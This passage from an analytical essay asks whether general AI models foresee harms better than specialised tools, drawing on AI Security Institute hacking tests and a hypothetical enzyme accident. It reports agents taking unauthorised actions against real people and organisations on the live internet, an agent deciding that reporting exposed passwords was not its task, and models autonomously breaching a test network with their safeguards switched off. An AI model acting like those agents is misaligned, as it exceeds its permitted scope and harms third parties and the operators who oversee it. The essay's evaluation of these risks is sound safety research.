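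Limiting an agent's intelligence makes sense as a protection against an AI that tries to seize power, because a narrow agent is less able to plot against its operators. But it may make accidents more likely, because the agent may not foresee that an action will, for example, black out a continent. Limiting what the agent can do protects against both dangers. Bengio and colleagues recommend such limits for narrow agents and suggest adding the guardrail, which would provide the foresight the agent lacks.

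"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" admits that people could misuse the Scientist AI it proposes. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wider assessment by more than 100 experts. The United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and 29 nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report covers general-purpose AI, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

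But the experts also looked at specialised tools. Fattahi (2026), in a briefing also called *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists their findings that AI agents have reached the top 5 percent in hacking competitions and that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools could be misused. Which kind of system is more dangerous may therefore differ between hacking and biology.

### Hacking

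The best evidence about hacking is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body, tests leading AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of these, a small network with weak defences and a way in that the designers had left deliberately. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

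They left none in Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route through such a network by itself. Two of the three OpenAI models did so in every run they completed.

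| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded 12 times in a row, which would happen only about 5 percent of the time if its true success rate were 78 percent, so its true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

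Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains how the test differed from a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use, and no security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though they had no login details. But they couldn't use the internet. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

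The result therefore doesn't show that these models could stay hidden in a real company or do lasting damage there. GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded between 14 and 17 percent of the time at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

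Even so, the ability is serious. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", a rating it gives if, for example, a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its own results support the rating.

How the Astra models got through Zero Energy gives some support to premise 1. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen models do in its earlier tests. They seem to have needed a good causal model of the network, whereas a fuzzer can find a flaw without understanding anything.

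Their hacking skill also came with broad knowledge. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute increasingly sees such skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. The broad knowledge seems to have come first. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but it could surely have explained why a hospital needs working computers. This order supports the foresight argument, because it means general models can foresee the harm from a serious break-in before they can carry one out.

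It doesn't show that the models will think about that harm during an attack. Zero Energy had no real users to hurt, and the institute tested only whether the models could break in.

### Biology

Some of the most capable AI systems in biology are specialised. A *biological design tool* learns from data such as the sequences and measured shapes of proteins, and either predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes new molecules with a desired property. A general language model can explain what a protein does, but a scientist who wants to know a new protein's shape will normally use a program like AlphaFold.

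*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a guide to the International AI Safety Report's section on biology, describes a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research over the preceding year. The figure of 23 percent gives some idea of the risk, but it is a share of the high-performing tools, not of all biological tools, and it doesn't measure the chance that any of them will cause harm.

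The figure also concerns misuse, and people who misuse a tool usually intend the harm. A tool with no obvious potential for misuse could still contribute to an accident. If such a tool had proposed diclofenac as a painkiller, an assessor looking for weapons would have had no reason to worry, but the drug would still have killed the vultures.

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems lead? | General models | Specialised models, for some design tasks |
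| What do they learn from? | Text and code of many kinds | Mainly biological data |
| Can a tester ask them about wider effects? | Yes | Usually not |
| Who can foresee the harm? | The model and its user | The user |
| What has to happen before the output does harm? | Sometimes nothing, because the model can carry out the attack itself | Someone has to make and use the design |

The difference probably comes from the work involved. Hacking consists largely of reading and writing code, which general models practise anyway, and a computer can check an attempt within seconds. Much of what a protein designer needs to know isn't written down in words, and checking a design takes time in a laboratory. This may change, because general models improve quickly and developers can also train them on biological data.

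### Whose accident is it?

Suppose a recycling company uses a design tool to find an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that breaks down a common plastic. The tool scores each candidate by how fast it works and how long it lasts in water. An employee orders the candidate with the best score, and it works well. But some of it escapes in the waste water, and over the next year it eats through plastic pipes and cable covers across the city.

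One could object that this is a human accident and not an AI catastrophe, as one person in the LessWrong exchange about narrow AI said of a nanotechnology experiment. The company decided what to make, and the employee could have thought of the pipes. The tool had no aims and took no action, so it is no more to blame than a calculator is when a bridge falls because the engineer forgot about the wind.

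This seems right about responsibility. If we called it an AI disaster, the company might escape some of the blame, and other companies might learn the wrong lesson. But as with the nanotechnology experiment, whether the foresight argument is right doesn't depend on the label. People who worry about accidents want to know whether AI could help to cause a disaster that nobody foresaw, and in this story it did.

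The comparison with a calculator also leaves out how much less the tool's user has to know. Without the tool, a chemist might have needed ten years to develop the enzyme. In that time she would have learned a great deal about it, including some of its dangers, and might have noticed it attacking a hose in the laboratory. Such knowledge isn't always enough, as CFCs showed, but an employee could use the tool to get the design in an afternoon and have the same power without that knowledge.

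Other people could supply the missing foresight, but each may know only part of what matters. The tool's makers don't know what its users will ask for. The manufacturer has the design but doesn't know that the enzyme will end up in waste water. A regulator knows which tests to require for familiar dangers, but not for a new one like this.

In this case the company overlooked something simple, since everyone there knows that pipes can be made of plastic. If it paid someone to ask what else the enzyme could break down, and to test it on those things before anyone ordered more, it would probably avoid the accident. To prevent harms like this one, the company needs someone with ordinary knowledge and time to think about what could go wrong.

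### When a general agent runs the tool

Now suppose the company gives the whole job to an AI agent built from a general model. The agent chooses the design tool, picks the enzyme and places the order. The result is harder to call a human accident, because no person chose the enzyme. Premise 2 also becomes more plausible, because the agent has knowledge of pipes and cables that the tool lacks.

The agent may still be unable to tell from the design whether the enzyme attacks the kind of plastic in the pipes. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A guardrail for a design tool would therefore need to understand both the molecule and the world outside the laboratory, and a general model may understand the molecule less well than the tool does. But if the agent realises that the enzyme might damage pipes, it can run another tool or ask someone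 to test a piece of pipe.

A general agent may know about the danger but fail to think of it, or think of it and go ahead anyway, as agents have done in other settings. It may also do things that nobody asked for. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking challenge that involved GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of these agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

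The AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. But AlphaFold would never do anything like what these agents did. A company that puts a general agent in charge of a design tool gains the agent's knowledge, but also the risk that the agent will use the company's accounts and suppliers in unintended ways.

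The agent's knowledge may also make people less careful. Suppose an employee working alone would think of the pipes 40 percent of the time, and the agent would 70 percent of the time. If they check independently, they both miss the danger 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent of the time. If the employee stops checking because she trusts the agent, this rises to 30 percent. If the agent also assumes that safety is her responsibility, the danger may go unnoticed every time. This could happen, since one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task.

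### Where the argument is strongest

The foresight argument is strongest for general models that hack, though Premise 3 is still doubtful for them. Breaking into a hardened network seems to have required a good causal model of it, and the models that managed this also know a great deal about the people who depend on computers. The argument is weakest for specialised design tools, which can help produce something harmful without containing any information about whom it would hurt. A general agent running such a tool falls in between, because it knows about the world but may not understand what the tool has made.

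This ranking depends on how companies currently build AI. The AI systems that are best at hacking so far have broad knowledge, but no one has shown that skilled hacking requires it. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers can distil a narrow system from a general one by training a model on the general model's output for a single task. The result is often cheaper to run, so companies and criminals both have a reason to try this with hacking.

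If such a model got through Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra but couldn't explain what would happen to patients when a hospital's computers stopped working, the foresight argument would be as weak for hacking as it is for biology. If a general model became better than the specialised tools at designing molecules, the argument would become stronger for biology, because the system designing the molecules would also have some knowledge of the world they would enter.

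The institute could also learn more about general models by adding a simulated hospital to its next test network. If the quickest route to the goal shut down the hospital's computers and a slower route did not, the models' choices would give some evidence about whether they use their knowledge. The testers could then repeat the test with a neutral mention of the hospital, to help tell whether models that took the quickest route had overlooked the harm or disregarded it.
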